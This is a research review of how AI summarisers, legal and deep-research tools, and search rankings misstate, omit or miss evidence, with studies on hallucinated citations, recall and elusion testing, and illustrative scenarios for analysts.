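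An internal archive is harder for outsiders to influence, but analysts rarely rely on one alone. The British analysts whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to compare secret reports with public material. If an agent searches both and merges what it finds, a page written and promoted by the person or organization it describes could end up in the same paragraph as an informant's report.

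## What do AI summaries leave out or distort?

An AI tool that has found the right documents can still misreport them, and an analyst who reads only its summary may carry the errors into her conclusion. Researchers have measured error rates from under 1% to well over half, depending on the kind of error, the model and how strictly they count. They know least about omissions, which are also the hardest errors to notice.

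### Five kinds of error

Suppose an analyst's files include this short, invented report:

> In March, inspectors tested 40 wells in the northern district and found too much arsenic in 12 of them. They think it may come from a disused mine, but they have not tested the soil. A local farmer blames a tannery. When the inspectors retested the 12 wells in May, nine were safe.

An assistant might summarise it like this:

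> Wells in the region contain unsafe levels of arsenic, which comes from a disused mine. Inspectors also blame a tannery, which the government has fined.

| Error | In the summary | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | Wells in the region are unsafe | 12 of 40 wells in one district had too much arsenic |
| Lost qualification | The arsenic comes from a mine | It may come from a mine, but nobody has tested the soil |
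| Wrong attribution | Inspectors blame a tannery | A farmer blames it |
| Invention | The government has fined the tannery | No mention of a fine |
| Omission | No mention of the second test | Nine of the 12 wells were safe in May |

A reader can't tell from the summary alone that it is wrong. A careful one might wonder how many wells the inspectors tested, or happen to know that there was no fine. Without outside knowledge, almost the only errors she can confirm in a summary are contradictions, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

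With the report beside her, she can find four of the five errors by checking each statement in the summary against it. She can't find the omission this way, because no statement leads her to the May results. She has to read the whole report and judge what belonged in the summary, since every summary leaves things out. Leaving out the month of the first test would do little harm, but leaving out the second test could change what the analyst tells people about their water.

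### Overgeneralised summaries of science

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals with 4,900 summaries of them by ten language models. They tested the six newer models in March 2025. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or limit, reported a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

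By this measure, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share of the newer models' summaries of those abstracts that had one, both when the models were simply asked for a summary and when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
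| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when told not to, but they did not test that explanation. An analyst therefore can't assume that asking for an accurate summary will make it more accurate.

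Some of the changes they counted would mislead hardly anyone. For example, an abstract reports that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and the summary changes this to "is associated". Other changes matter more. In one trial, the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. A doctor who read only that sentence would not learn how short the trial was, or that it compared the drug only with a placebo.

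Human experts were less likely to generalise when they summarised the same research. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that experts write for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

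Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude, because its summaries did not overgeneralise significantly more than the originals. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak, however. Its rate of 40% was not a significant increase over the originals (p = 0.064), but ChatGPT-4.5's nearly identical 41% was (p = 0.047). Most of the newer models also overgeneralised more than the older ones, which shows that a newer model is not necessarily more faithful. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

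### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers. They evaluated more than 3,000 in June and July 2025, according to a companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC.

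The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. The most common cause was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. For example, an assistant might attribute an incorrect claim to a broadcaster. The Sofia Globe's *Study* also reported that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 45% average describes none of the four assistants well. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

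ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the share of assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 results to 37% in the later test. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of that test, since the overall figure was 45%. When the EBU (2025) published the results in October 2025, it was pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The journalists were judging how assistants treated news from organisations like their own, so independent raters would make the result more convincing.

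### Legal research tools

Sellers of AI legal research tools have claimed that their products avoid inventing answers because the software looks up real legal documents before it writes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), using 202 questions between March and May 2024. They publicly registered the questions first so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

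An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citations for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

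GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more than any of these tools, so looking up documents did help. Practical Law's hallucination rate seems as low as that of Lexis+ only because so many of its answers were incomplete. Practical Law hallucinated in nearly half of its complete answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+.

Many of the errors involved real documents, unlike the invented cases for which courts have punished lawyers. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised people's rights over what they created in an online game, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued. Lexis+ described a Missouri law against camping on state land but left out that the court in the real case it cited had struck the law down. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed this omission.

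Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overturned cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software was designed to suppress citations to cases that are no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers from bad sources removed citations from the statements that most needed checking.

About a third of the questions covered differences between courts or recent changes in the law, and 11% contained a false assumption, so the set may have been harder than a lawyer's usual work. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, and they were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions.

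A later test found higher accuracy in other products. In *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. When the products gave an answer, their accuracy was 78% to 81%. Their overall scores, which also covered the quality of citations and presentation, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The lawyers lost some points because their shorter answers left out elements the graders were looking for.

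The 2024 and 2025 tests used different products, questions and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were all missing from the second test. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, which would favour products that did well, and at least one of the companies tested was its customer. The second test is good evidence that some tools can match lawyers on questions of this kind, but it doesn't show whether Lexis+ or Westlaw has improved.

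### Citations in long research reports

"Deep research" agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with dozens of citations. A citation is useful only if the source exists and supports the claim attached to it. Newer models have made much clearer progress on citing real sources than on making sure those sources support their claims.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 audit of AI search engines, which found that the cited sources fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences. Many systems at that time also left claims without any citation, which the strongest recent models rarely do. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested answers to clinical questions and found that the older GPT-4.1 mini cited a source for 48% of its claims under the strictest count, compared with 98% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

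AI systems still cite some sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten AI systems. It classed an address as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses failed this test, although a few may have been real pages that the archive never saved. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate and cited about 113 addresses per report, so a typical report would have contained about 15 invented ones. Such errors are easy to fix, however. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link-checking tool, confirmed broken links fell below 1%.

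Citations to real sources that don't support the claim are a bigger problem than invented sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical questions. Only about 35 referred to papers or trials that did not exist, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. Checking only whether each source existed would therefore have missed about 740 bad citations.

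*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found the same pattern in deep research reports by 14 models. The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |

Nearly all the citations led to working pages on the right subject, which might have reassured a reader even when the page did not support the claim. Two of the newer models scored lower than their predecessors on whether the cited pages supported the claims. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

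Rates like these are approximate because researchers often use another language model to judge whether a page supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight such judges on deliberately difficult citations. Their F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 (1 is perfect), and the differences were too small to show which judge was best.

Errors can also build up as material passes between agents. One agent may read a page and write a note, a second may combine it with other notes, and a third may turn them into a report. If the first note lacks a citation, the third agent may repeat the claim without one or attach a source that covers only part of it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates these failures from plain invention by comparing each agent's output with the material it received. An analyst who sees only the finished report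 cannot make that comparison.

### Which errors do experts notice?

Most of these measurements start from the statements in an answer, so they capture little of what it left out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists to assess answers about their own papers. The team first sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 types. Ten other scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist based on the error types.

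All ten experts found incomplete answers without the checklist. Eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point, and four noticed that one had ignored a whole relevant section. They could do this because they knew the papers. They worried that someone who had not read a paper closely would have no way of knowing that an answer had ignored an important section.

Other omissions were less obvious. One answer correctly listed four measurements that engineers had used to test microphones but left out the test conditions, without which the results could mislead. In another case, a scientist asked how a type of lens-like device is made and received an account of its properties and uses. The scientist said that "none of it's wrong" but "it's not the question that was asked."

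The system also sometimes reported that a paper contained no information on a topic that was the paper's main subject. An analyst who trusted such a reply might tell a decision-maker that no evidence existed.

The scientists were much worse at noticing false citations. Only one noticed any without the checklist, after spotting mistakes in their own name. The paper's table lists eight more who found them with the checklist, but its text mentions only five. The scientists had compared the answers with their papers and carefully checked technical details, but they may not have known that AI systems invent references, or may not have had time to check them.

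The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that could run on the researchers' own computers, and gave it no more than about 60 sentences from the papers for each question, so some of the omissions may have come from the search step rather than the model's writing. Current models can read several whole papers at once and would probably make fewer of these errors. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the scientists, who missed false references in answers about their own work even though they were looking for faults.

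### Do readers open the sources?

Citations let readers check a summary, but the public seldom uses them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their searches.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
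| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, and people who ask a simple question may need only a one-line answer. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. PPC Land reports that Google called the method flawed and said the searches did not represent its traffic. The finding that only 1% clicked a cited source is less affected by the difference in search types, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with other searches. That figure may be slightly too low, since Pew collected only the first three sources in each summary.

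A legal opinion or an intelligence assessment matters much more than most everyday searches, so professionals presumably open more sources than this, though it is unclear how many more. The NASA scientists did go back to the papers, but they had set aside two hours to evaluate 12 answers, about ten minutes each.

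## Are errors in ranking as visible to users as errors in an assistant's answer?

Errors in ranking are usually less visible to users than errors in an assistant's answer. When a ranking system puts an important document too low, the list of results still looks normal. A factual error in an assistant's answer is at least on the page, where somebody could check it, though people often don't check and so can miss it. Many assistants also depend on a ranked search, so a single answer can contain both kinds of error.

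### How an error becomes visible

A user can discover an error in three ways. She may notice something wrong in what she sees, such as a word, a number or an obvious gap. She may be able to compare it with something else, such as the original document or her own knowledge. Or later events may expose the error.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a chemical plant was running in early March, when the fish in a nearby river died. A search returns 600 reports. She reads the first 50, most of which say the owners closed the plant in January. Ranked 140th is a note from the power company, which recorded heavy electricity use at the plant throughout March. She also asks an assistant to summarise an inspector's report. The inspector found the plant idle on 4 February, but the assistant gives the date as 4 March.

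Both errors push her towards the same wrong conclusion. The wrong date doesn't look suspicious, but it is on her screen, and she could compare it with the inspector's report in under a minute. The low ranking is almost invisible to her, because the first page of results would look the same if the electricity company's note did not exist. She can see from the total of 600 that she hasn't read everything, but not whether any of the rest matters. To reach the note, she would have to read another 90 reports with no reason to expect anything useful, which would take three hours at two minutes each. Reading all the remaining reports would take about 18 hours.

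Her own knowledge might expose either error. She may remember that the inspector was abroad in March, or she may search for electricity records because she realises that a working plant uses a lot of power. Thinking of that search takes more imagination, because nothing on the screen prompts it.

Later events are a less dependable way to discover ranking errors. If the electricity company testifies in court a year later, the analyst will learn that her conclusion was wrong. But she may not learn that the company's note was in her search results, so she could blame a lack of evidence and keep trusting the ranking.

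### The lawyers who believed they had found 75%

The best-known evidence that experts misjudge what a search has missed comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). The study tested IBM's search program STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that the defence needed in a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers took part, and said they had to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request and regarded all of that 75% as essential.

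The lawyers made 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. A lawyer judged each batch of documents and could ask for any number of further searches. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They picked out parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents, drew random samples from them and had the lawyers judge these too. The lawyers did not know that the samples came from outside their own results. For the 40 requests measured, recall averaged 20% and passed 75% for only one. These figures are upper limits, because they leave out any relevant documents outside the parts that Blair and Maron sampled.

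Precision averaged 79%. If 100 documents were relevant to a request, the lawyers would typically have received about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant, and never seen the other 80 relevant ones. A batch of mostly useful documents may have reassured them. Blair and Maron tested this by looking at the requests where a lawyer was satisfied with the first batch. Precision on those was 85%, but the difference from the average was not statistically significant. With only 40 requests, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

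The lawyers were good judges of the documents they saw. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, their verdicts were almost perfectly consistent. But to notice that documents were missing, they would have had to remember what was in 350,000 pages, and people recognise things much better than they recall them. When the lawyers ran the searches for five requests themselves, they found an average of 15% of the relevant documents, compared with 11% for the paralegals, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

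Recall was low mainly because nobody could predict which words the documents would use. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Critics tended to write "accident", while people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred something like "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" would therefore have returned a larger share of the critics' documents than of the others, and a reader could have mistaken that slant for the balance of the evidence.

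In another case, Blair and Maron found that documents referred to a single technical system as "trap correction", "wire warp", the "Roman circle method" and, in a city where engineers had tested it, the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The 20% is not an estimate for current tools, since software that searches by meaning would probably connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation", although it might still miss the "air truck". The experiment also covered only one lawsuit and two lawyers. The exact size of the lawyers' mistake is uncertain because they were agreeing that a search had passed a threshold, not giving their own estimate. They seem to have believed what they signed, though, since Blair and Maron report that the results astonished them.

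STAIRS mostly selected documents instead of ranking them, but a reader who never opens the document ranked 140th misses it just as if the software had left it out. The lawyers' overconfidence is more likely to carry over to newer tools than their low recall, because users of any search tool judge it by what it returns.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Experiments on fault trees suggest that people underestimate omissions even in a subject they know well. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. One group of mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car not starting belonged to each branch. A second group did the same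 with three of the main branches removed.

If the second group had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all the cases from those branches to "all other problems". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first group put 40 cases in the three branches and 10 in "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 in "all other problems". Someone who puts only 25 there has spread the other 25 across the remaining branches, and so overestimates how common ignition faults, for example, are. Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to what the tree left out.

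A page of search results gives its user less help in noticing omissions than the shortened tree gave the mechanics. The tree had a branch for everything it did not list, so the mechanics had to estimate numerically how much was missing, which an analyst reading 50 results never has to do. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about the analyst, because she can search again and is weighing documents instead of estimating how often cars break down.

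Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons for the effect: availability (the missing causes may not come to mind), ambiguity (people may be unsure what belongs in which branch) and credibility (people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important). Availability and credibility could both matter in a search. The analyst may never think of electricity records, or she may think of them but assume that the tool would have ranked them near the top if they mattered. Reminding her that such records exist would help only in the first case.

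According to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter in a CIA book for intelligence analysts, people seldom account for missing evidence and are too easily impressed by consistent evidence. A ranked list could encourage both habits. Documents near the top resemble the query and therefore often resemble each other. Fifty reports that a plant has closed may look like overwhelming evidence even if they all repeat one announcement by its owners.

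In the 2026 commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, the psychologist Macnamara warns of the same problem, calling it the "illusion of exploratory breadth", a term from earlier work by Messeri and Crockett. People under this illusion believe they have explored a whole problem when they have explored only the narrower part that an AI system presented.

Macnamara's example is a researcher who collects results from earlier studies to combine them. A careful researcher reads each article and its supplementary files, follows links to the data and looks for other versions, such as a dissertation that gives more detail. A language model that extracts results from only the article's PDF can give the impression that it has covered everything known about the study. The researcher might then record a figure as unreported when it is in the supplement.

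Macnamara offers no data on how common the illusion is and proposes that researchers measure it. One way would be to ask people what share of the relevant material they think they have seen and compare their answers with the true share. Blair and Maron did something close to this in 1985 with a program that only matched words, so the illusion doesn't depend on AI. An assistant could strengthen the illusion, because a finished answer looks more complete than a list, or weaken it by stating which sources it had searched.

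### Errors that people could check but don't

Courts have punished lawyers who cited cases that an AI system had invented. Few errors are easier to check, because the case name is in the filing and anyone with a legal database can look it up within minutes. The lawyers did not look, and other people discovered that the cases did not exist.

These incidents show that when an error appears in the text, every later reader has another chance to catch it. If five readers each had an independent 10% chance of looking up the citation, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did. If the lawyer's search missed a relevant case, those readers would have no citation to look up. Opposing lawyers may find the missed case and cite it, so a trial can also expose a poor search. An intelligence assessment usually has no opponent who has searched the same archive.

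The punishments of lawyers who cited invented cases probably make invented citations seem easier to catch than they are, because the ones nobody looks up are never counted. In the experiment by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists noticed omissions more readily than false citations in answers about their own papers.

This result is the reverse of what the three conditions might seem to predict, since the false citations were visible in the text and the omissions were not. But the scientists could spot omissions from memory, whereas they would have had to look up the references. The lawyers in the STAIRS experiment couldn't spot omissions this way because they had no way of remembering everything in the collection. Whether users can see an error therefore depends on their knowledge as well as on the kind of error, and an analyst who is new to a subject has little knowledge to help spot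 either kind.

A ranked list also has an advantage over an assistant because it shows alternatives. The analyst can see the titles of reports she doesn't open, skip to the 14th page or sort all 600 reports by date, which might bring the electricity company's note close to the top. An assistant that replies with one paragraph and five citations offers none of this. But the analyst would need a reason to look further, and when Joachims and colleagues rearranged students' Google results, none of the students said they had suspected anything.

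### How assistants inherit and hide ranking errors

Suppose the analyst skips the list and asks the assistant whether the plant was running in March. The assistant runs the same search, reads the top 20 reports and answers that the plant was idle, citing five of them. She opens all five and each one supports the answer, but her conclusion is still wrong because the model that wrote the answer never received the electricity company's note. She may not know that the search found 580 other reports.

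Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted the errors of such assistants into 16 types across the four stages of producing an answer. The software cuts documents into short passages, retrieves those that best match the question, ranks these again more carefully and passes the top ones to a language model, which writes the answer. Leung and colleagues built such a system and tested it on questions about finance, law and medicine. They examined 377 wrong answers by hand and recorded the earliest stage at which each went wrong.

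| Stage of the first error | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting documents into passages | 77 | 20% |
| Retrieving passages | 161 | 43% |
| Ranking them again | 46 | 12% |
| Writing the answer | 93 | 25% |

Three-quarters of the wrong answers had therefore gone wrong before the model started writing. An answer with both a search error and a writing error was counted only as a search error, which raises the share attributed to the early stages. Leung and colleagues had also not tuned their system closely to the documents. When they split the documents at more sensible places and passed more passages to the model, the number of wrong answers in the whole English test fell from 832 to 534. Their automatic classification then put 54% of the errors at the writing stage, so the 75% figure may not be typical of commercial assistants.

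Even with access to every intermediate step, the automatic classifier agreed with people about which stage caused an error only 58% of the time. It attributed to the writing stage 60 of the 284 errors that people had traced to an earlier stage. A user who sees only the answer has much less information for finding the source of an error.

Some search errors do leave a trace in the answer. One question was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer prison sentence. The passage with Price's sentence ranked below the cut-off, so the model never received it. The system answered that Torres's four years was longer and added that Price's sentence was "not mentioned in the provided context". Price had received eight years. A careful reader would see that the comparison was unsound, but might think that Price's sentence was missing from the court's records rather than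 just from the passages given to the model.

Another question asked for the sentences of two defendants, and the answer gave only one. The reader can spot this gap because her question named both. The system was also asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, and it cited the country's location, climate and topography. It left out the specific reason in the source, that the country faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The search had missed that passage because the passage used "the country" instead of "the Philippines". Nothing in the question shows the reader that this reason is missing, and the answer reads as if it were complete.

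A wrong document can be easier for users to notice than a missing one. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on questions about US company filings and sorted their errors into 13 types, separating retrieval errors from errors in writing, financial reasoning and comprehension. On questions that compared companies or followed one company over several years, the search repeatedly returned material from the wrong company or year. If an assistant cites the 2022 report for a claim about 2023, a reader can see the mismatch without opening the source, as long as the citation shows the year.

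### Can the software warn the user?

A common way to detect doubtful answers is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, preprint, June 2026) explains why this often fails when the model relies on search. If every attempt draws on the same wrong documents, all are likely to give the same wrong answer. In one example, the model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and all five attempts named him.

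Julka tested two kinds of search on six sets of questions, with five attempts at each question. When the system searched for passages by meaning, all five attempts agreed on 59% of its wrong answers. When it searched a network of people, places and other items drawn from the documents, they agreed on 42%.

The rates varied widely by subject. They were below 10% for clinical questions, although each system made only about a dozen errors there. On one set of questions that required linking several facts from Wikipedia, they were 79% for search by meaning and 55% for the network. More attempts would not have solved the problem, since 68% of the errors from search by meaning on that set still showed no disagreement across 20 attempts.

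Search may not have caused all of these errors, because a model can also repeat a mistake it learned in training. Julka therefore treats the figures as upper limits on how often faulty retrieval is to blame. Of the network system's 141 wrong answers without disagreement, 89 have surviving search records. The search returned something in all 89 cases, so an assistant could have shown the user sources with its wrong answer.

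All the answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the rates may differ for stronger ones. Julka also measured agreement between attempts, but an assistant usually gives only one answer. Users therefore get no warning that several attempts would have disagreed unless the software makes those attempts and reports the result.

Checking the search as well as the answer worked better, but few answers passed. Julka accepted an answer only if the attempts agreed, the retrieved passages supported it and the network connected it to the question. An automated judge rated 91.9% of the accepted answers correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Only 7.7% of answers met all three conditions, so out of 1,000 answers, 77 would pass, about six of them wrong, and someone would have to check the other 923 in another way.

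The table shows what different errors leave behind and who could find them.

| Error | Mark the user sees | Who can detect it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected the document | None | Someone who knows it exists | Ask people close to the events, or compare with another archive |
| The search did not match the document | None | Someone who searches in different words | Search again with terms from documents already found |
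| The document ranked too low in a list | An entry far down the list | A user who reads on, or a team that samples the unread results | Read below the usual stopping point |
| The document ranked too low for the assistant to read | Usually none, sometimes a phrase such as "not mentioned" | Someone with the assistant's search records | Compare what the search found with what the model received |
| The search returned the wrong year or company | A wrong date or name in the citation | The user | Compare the citation with the claim |
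| The assistant misstated a fact | The wrong fact | Any reader who has the source | Compare the statement with the source |
| The assistant invented a source | The false citation | Any reader with a suitable database | Look it up |

Users can't always get the search records they would need to spot a ranking error. If a commercial assistant doesn't show what its search returned, only the company that runs it could discover that the electricity company's note ranked 140th.

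### An experiment to compare the two errors

Blair and Maron studied missing documents without comparing them with misstatements, and Julka and Leung's team tested software without any users. A direct comparison would put both errors into the same task. Researchers could give analysts the 600 reports about the chemical plant, a ranked list and an assistant, then assign them at random to one of four groups:

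- The list has the electricity company's note in 140th place, and the assistant makes no mistakes.
- The list has the note near the top, but the assistant gives the wrong date for the inspector's visit.
- The analysts have no list, and the assistant answers from a search that ranked the note 140th.
- The list has the note near the top, and the assistant makes no mistakes.

The two errors would have to affect the answer equally. Otherwise, analysts might catch one more often simply because it mattered more. The researchers could check this beforehand by showing other analysts either the correct date or the missing note and measuring how much each changed their conclusions.

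At the end, every analyst would say whether anything seemed wrong or missing, and what. The group without errors would provide a baseline, because some people will always say that something could be missing. If 30% of analysts with the badly ranked note said so, and 25% of those without any error did too, the error would explain only five percentage points. The analysts would also estimate what share of the relevant reports they had seen, which would measure Macnamara's illusion directly. Records of which reports they opened would distinguish those who never saw the note from those who read it and dismissed it.

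The experiment would need about 80 analysts in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 20%. That is far more than the 29 people in the Bundeswehr University experiment. The researchers should also pass the finished assessments to a second reader, because a colleague who has the inspector's report could still correct the date after the analyst missed it.

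## How can one measure what a filter has missed?

An organisation can estimate how many relevant documents a filter has missed by having people judge a sample of the documents the filter discarded. It can also test the filter on documents already known to be relevant, or compare the filter's results with those of a second search. Each method depends on assumptions that can fail without anyone noticing, so a claim of 90% recall means little to a reader who doesn't know how it was measured.

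### Sampling the discarded documents

The most direct method is an elusion test. The team draws a random sample of the documents that the tool discarded, and someone judges whether each one is relevant. The share that are relevant is the elusion rate. To work out recall, the team also needs to know how many relevant documents the tool kept, which it can estimate from a second sample. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the formula:

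recall = relevant documents kept / (relevant documents kept + relevant documents discarded)

Each quantity on the right is the number of documents in that pile multiplied by the share of its sample that is relevant. Suppose a tool sorts 100,000 documents:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 10,000 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 8,000 |
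| Discarded | 90,000 | 1,500 | 15 (1%) | 900 |

Recall is 8,000/8,900, or about 90%. But the sample of 1,500 contained 15 relevant documents, and another random sample of that size might have contained 10 or 20. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.56% to 1.65%, so the tool missed between roughly 500 and 1,480 documents. Recall could therefore be from 84% to 94%, even if the figure of 8,000 is exactly right. The sample of kept documents adds much less uncertainty, because changing the 8,000 by a few hundred changes recall by less than one percentage point.

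Even if the sample contains no relevant documents, the tool may have missed some. If 180 of the 90,000 discarded documents were relevant, each document in the sample would have a 99.8% chance of being irrelevant, and all 1,500 would be irrelevant about 5% of the time (0.998 multiplied by itself 1,500 times). The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the tool missed no more than about 180. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit, 0.2% of the discarded documents. Missing 180 would barely reduce recall if the tool kept 8,000 relevant documents, but if it kept only 120, recall could be as low as 40%.

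Small samples are especially misleading. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so its true recall is 25%. A team that samples 100 documents from each pile will find no missed documents about one time in 20, and the formula will then give a recall of 100%. The average estimate is 31%, which is still too high. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to take small samples, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed document.

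A low elusion rate can also mislead if it isn't converted into recall. In a patent dispute over a neck fan, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two that it should have handed over, according to the decision published by FindLaw. That elusion rate is less than 0.1%, but it implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,780. Recall would be about 91% if the searches had found 5,000 relevant documents, but only about 50% if they had found 500.

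### What an elusion test can overlook

The test covers only the pile that the team samples from. The law firm Sidley's account of the cooling-fan case describes a pile containing both documents that matched none of the search terms and documents that matched but that reviewers judged irrelevant. Leaving out the second group hides the reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an invented example in which lawyers have read one million of five million documents and marked 250,000 as relevant. A sample of the unread documents suggests that another 80,000 are relevant, so recall appears to be 76%. When the team also samples the documents that the lawyers read, it finds that they wrongly rejected hundreds of thousands, and recall falls to about 40% (because of an error in the published table, the exact figure could be 37% or 42%).

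A keyword search that runs before the ranking software can hide losses in the same way. A seller who tests only the software can advertise a recall much higher than that of the whole process. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) give an example in which the software alone has 80% recall, but overall recall is 42% after losses from the keyword search and the human reviewers.

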